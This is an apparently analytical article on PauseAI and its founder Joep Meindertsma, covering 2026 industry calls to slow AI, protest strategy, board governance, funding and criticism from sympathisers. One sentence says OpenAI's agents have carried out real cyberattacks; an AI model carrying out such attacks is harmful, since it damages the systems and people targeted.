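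Amodei went further on 12 September, writing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He proposed giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, followed by coordination among democracies and then worldwide. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). OpenAI had already said in August that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

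Dutch radio called this a pause, but Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. Meindertsma would forbid the next frontier model until somebody showed that it was safe, whereas Amodei would let developers continue more slowly. Their views are closest on AI that builds its own successors, because Amodei now wants the law to set "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

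Others think the attention to catastrophe is a mistake. In *Doomerism does not dominate the AI debate by coincidence*, Walraven (2026) objected that hypothetical risks distract people from the harm AI is already doing. He was writing after Amodei and other technology leaders met President Trump in late September and produced an agreement of little more than 300 words. The objection also applies to Meindertsma, who told Greenberg in 2024 that he was mostly interested in the risks of models that did not exist yet. But cyberattacks by AI were one of those risks at the time, and OpenAI's agents have since carried out real ones.

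On NPO Radio 1 in September, two professors disagreed about the prospects for a pause. Rob van den Hoven van Genderen, who specialises in AI and robot law, expected that China would never join a treaty and that the United States would then refuse to pause too. The philosopher Lode Lauwaert was more hopeful, because countries had turned against human cloning before any scandal forced them to. The broadcaster did not quote Meindertsma, and it is unclear whether he has commented publicly on the companies' change of position.

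## From leading PauseAI to chairing its board, 2023 to 2026

When AI companies began to call for a slowdown in September 2026, Meindertsma was still chairman of PauseAI's board but no longer ran the organisation. Maxime Fournes, a machine-learning engineer who had led the French group, had become chief executive in December 2025. Before that, Meindertsma had led the campaign for two and a half years as it grew from an online chat group into an international organisation.

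### How he thought protest worked

In an interview with Clearer Thinking recorded around the end of 2023, Meindertsma said that protests help to shape public opinion because journalists report on them and people share them on social media, which gets others talking about the subject. By this theory, a protest by seven people can work if a reporter comes, as one did in Brussels. PauseAI's organisers therefore discussed locations at length, looking for a company office, a parliament or a conference venue where the protest would make sense as a story.

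But the theory depends on novelty. Meindertsma said journalists covered the first protests well because nobody else was doing anything similar, but hardly covered the later ones. He feared the idea of pausing AI would become boring. PauseAI was therefore putting more effort into recruiting people, who handed out flyers or made YouTube videos, and protests had become a small part of its work.

Meindertsma cited surveys in which about 70% of people wanted to slow AI down and about 60% wanted to ban superintelligence. Greenberg suggested that politicians might ignore such answers because voters think about health care and schools day to day, and Meindertsma thought he was probably right. If so, more publicity would achieve little unless somebody also got concerned people to act, which was another reason to recruit.

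A co-founder of PauseAI Australia described this problem in the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a funding appeal that PauseAI published in June 2026. The co-founder recalled that at a first meeting with a politician's office, a staff member claimed no constituent had ever raised AI with them. Yet in Australian surveys, four fifths of people were concerned about AI's negative effects.

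Under Fournes, PauseAI has centred its strategy on this problem. It argues that politicians who privately agree with it will not act until they see that voters care, and it uses protests to show them how many do. Crowd size therefore matters much more than it did in Meindertsma's theory.

A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, objected that the American government had just banned Anthropic's model Fable without any visible public pressure. Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without such pressure, but replied that "what one executive can do overnight without a constituency, another one can undo overnight". This is a good reply in the case of a treaty, which has to outlast the governments that sign it.

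### The foundation and his job at Ontola

The international organisation, PauseAI Global, has been a Dutch foundation, Stichting PauseAI, since 13 February 2024. A *stichting* has a board but no members in the legal sense, so joining PauseAI does not in itself give anyone a vote. The foundation has charitable status, which lets donors deduct their gifts from tax. Its goal, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, is to "mitigate the most catastrophic risks of AI". This doesn't mention a pause, so the foundation could support a different policy without changing its purpose. Meindertsma had told Greenberg that he would advocate a better strategy if he saw one.

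He chairs a board of three. The secretary is Otto Barten, with whom he wrote the 2023 article proposing a pause. The treasurer is almost certainly the Michiel van den Ingh who was Argu's first chief executive. Founders of small organisations often choose people they already know, but such a board is a weaker check on him than a board of outsiders would be.

The British and American groups became legal entities before the international one. PauseAI UK dates from 28 December 2023 and PauseAI US from 24 January 2024, according to an earlier version of PauseAI's *Legal information*. National groups typically managed their own strategy, website and social media accounts, and their leaders met regularly to coordinate.

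Meindertsma probably remained chief executive of Ontola after putting his job on hold, but gave up most of the work. A podcast biography from April 2024 still listed him as chief executive and described him as working on Atomic Data. He could not draw a salary from the foundation, which pays its board members only their expenses. It is not publicly known whether he still heads Ontola in 2026.

### Growth, and who organised it

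PauseAI had about 800 people on its Discord server when Meindertsma spoke to Greenberg, but its largest protest had drawn "maybe 20 people". Many of the protesters were software or AI engineers, and he wanted a more varied group.

In May 2024, before an international AI summit in Seoul, PauseAI held protests in thirteen countries, including Brazil, Germany and Australia. Meindertsma led the international organisation at the time, but local volunteers probably did most of the work in each country. PauseAI consisted almost entirely of volunteers, divided into teams with their own leaders. Felix De Simone, rather than Meindertsma, led the team that managed the others.

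By late 2024 PauseAI had 2,000 members and dozens of local groups, according to its job advertisement (PauseAI, 2024). Just over 100 members, about one in twenty, had registered as volunteers. The organisation still had no paid staff and was seeking an organising director to work closely with Meindertsma and coach the local groups. These figures show growing interest but reflect different levels of commitment, since joining a Discord server takes a minute and running a local group can take up most of somebody's free time.

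In June 2025 PauseAI held what it called its biggest protest yet outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. A few dozen people came, according to *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Transformer's article about the London protests, so the individual protests of 2024 must have been small too. The same month, about 60 volunteers from around the world attended the first PauseCon, a training conference. The British group ran it for PauseAI Global, according to the group's own *One year of PauseAI UK*.

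The largest protest came in February 2026, after Meindertsma had handed over the leadership. At the protest's peak, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Pull the Plug, which organised the march with PauseAI, counted 500 people over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. A former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion had started Pull the Plug a few months earlier. The group wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI.

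Many of the marchers had come for reasons other than the risk of extinction. Some worried about the water that data centres use, and one illustrator had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". The turnout is therefore better evidence of an alliance's ability to draw a crowd than of how many people share Meindertsma's main fear.

### The handover to Fournes

PauseAI announced the change in early December 2025. According to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, Fournes became worried about AI after the release of GPT-3.5 in 2022, took a sabbatical and joined the campaign in November 2023. French publications had run about 30 articles on his group's protests, and many of his podcast appearances had passed 100,000 views. He had thus kept the media interested, which Meindertsma had found difficult.

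The announcement did not mention Meindertsma, and neither he nor PauseAI is known to have explained publicly why he stepped back. PauseAI already listed him as chairman in October 2024, and he kept that position when he gave up the daily leadership in December 2025.

One possible reason for the handover is that the foundation can pay staff but not board members, so Meindertsma could not have become a paid chief executive without leaving the board. The handover may also simply have been part of an effort to make PauseAI more professional. A leadership team of around twenty people, whose attendance varied between meetings, had set its direction until a small paid executive team replaced it.

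According to PauseAI, the board approves the strategy, the annual budget and major structural changes, but does not intervene in day-to-day operations. Fournes is responsible for strategy, the budget and important outside relationships. As chairman, Meindertsma can therefore help to stop a plan he thinks is wrong, but he does not run campaigns.

The same three people were on the board in May 2026, and no later change is known. Fournes was still chief executive in September, when he urged people working in AI safety to drop everything for a few days and contact journalists and politicians. He thought the sudden surge in public interest might be a chance they would not get again. This was close to Meindertsma's original theory, except that PauseAI was now responding to news others had made.

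PauseAI has done all this with little money. It said in its appeal that its total budget since 2023 was less than $600,000. One donor, Greg Colbourn, reported in *Greg Colbourn's Shortform* giving $180,000 to PauseAI US and PauseAI Global combined. In June 2026 PauseAI Global had enough money to last until October. Fournes then announced a donation that would add about two months, to December, and said that PauseAI would go back to relying on volunteers if the money ran out. It is not publicly known whether PauseAI has found more. A volunteer in Australia wrote that the group there did not depend on this funding and would carry on.

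### Criticism from people who share its concern

Many people who want to slow AI down keep their distance from PauseAI. The commenter from CeSIA thought PauseAI was well worth funding but said it had a poor reputation. The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence had attracted far more support than a similar one by PauseAI, even though surveys showed a pause was popular.

Fournes replied that the institute had more reach, having spent $17 million in 2024. He added that scientists such as Yoshua Bengio deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI to protect a position in the middle. Money can explain why fewer members of the public signed, but a bigger budget won't persuade prominent scientists to sign if they think being associated with PauseAI would reduce their influence.

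Critics also disagree about how broad the campaign should be. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, protests against a future superintelligence "can only rally so many people". The London march was meant to be broader, but one participant complained that a speaker from PauseAI had not mentioned extinction. Transformer reported that PauseAI's leaders did speak about existential risk that day, so the complaint may apply to only one of several speeches.

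The participant also disputed PauseAI's claim that people at the closing assembly had decided independently to support a pause. By the participant's account, the organisers had agreed on that demand before the march, and the groups at the assembly mostly listed their worries. This account is more convincing than PauseAI's because it describes what happened at the tables and comes from someone who was considering a donation.

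A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. In response, the group steers conversations with politicians back to extinction. That seems a sensible compromise, but it becomes harder to maintain as more people join for other reasons.

The variety of motives also strengthens the objection, relayed by a commenter named Tsvi, that experienced political actors tend to take over movements built by less experienced people. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American regulator meant to protect the public from the railways. The railways may have ended up using it to suppress competition. AI companies could similarly support a treaty that exempted "safety research" and then continue their own work while the treaty stopped everyone else's. Tsvi did not think this was a good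 enough reason to give up campaigning.

Another commenter pointed out that the railway example counts against any regulator, whether or not a public movement demanded it. Fournes argued that a precise demand protects PauseAI, because people who have organised around a pause are harder to redirect than people who are merely angry about AI. He is probably right about the committed volunteers, but it is less clear that the demand would hold together the half who came for something else.

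A further problem is that PauseAI Global has no group in the United States or China, where companies develop most frontier AI. One sympathetic commenter gave this as the main reason for not donating, and guessed that a treaty was three times as likely to succeed if American rather than Australian policymakers started it. Australian volunteers answered that their country has good relations with the United States and trades heavily with China. They also thought that countries outside the rivalry could propose terms that neither side would regard as surrender. That may help once the two governments are willing to negotiate, but it does little to persuade them to start.

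PauseAI US does campaign in America, but it is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore. Dave Kasten, another commenter, argued that nobody can evaluate PauseAI Global without considering what the American group does. He accused Elmore of repeatedly making personal attacks on him and others working on AI safety, and said that both organisations had refused his requests to oppose the attacks. Alvaro Cuba of PauseAI US defended Elmore's posts as a way of confronting people with the belief that advancing AI is morally wrong. Kasten replied with examples, including posts that he said compared him to a supporter of slavery.

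PauseAI Global answered that the two groups have different leaders and approaches. This is true, but most people who see the shared name won't know it. Kasten also wanted a fuller account of how closely the organisations were linked at the start, and others asked why they were separate at all. A member of Fournes's staff left the question for him to answer when he returned from leave. Meindertsma was leading the campaign when the American group registered, so he could probably explain the separation, but he is not known to have done so.
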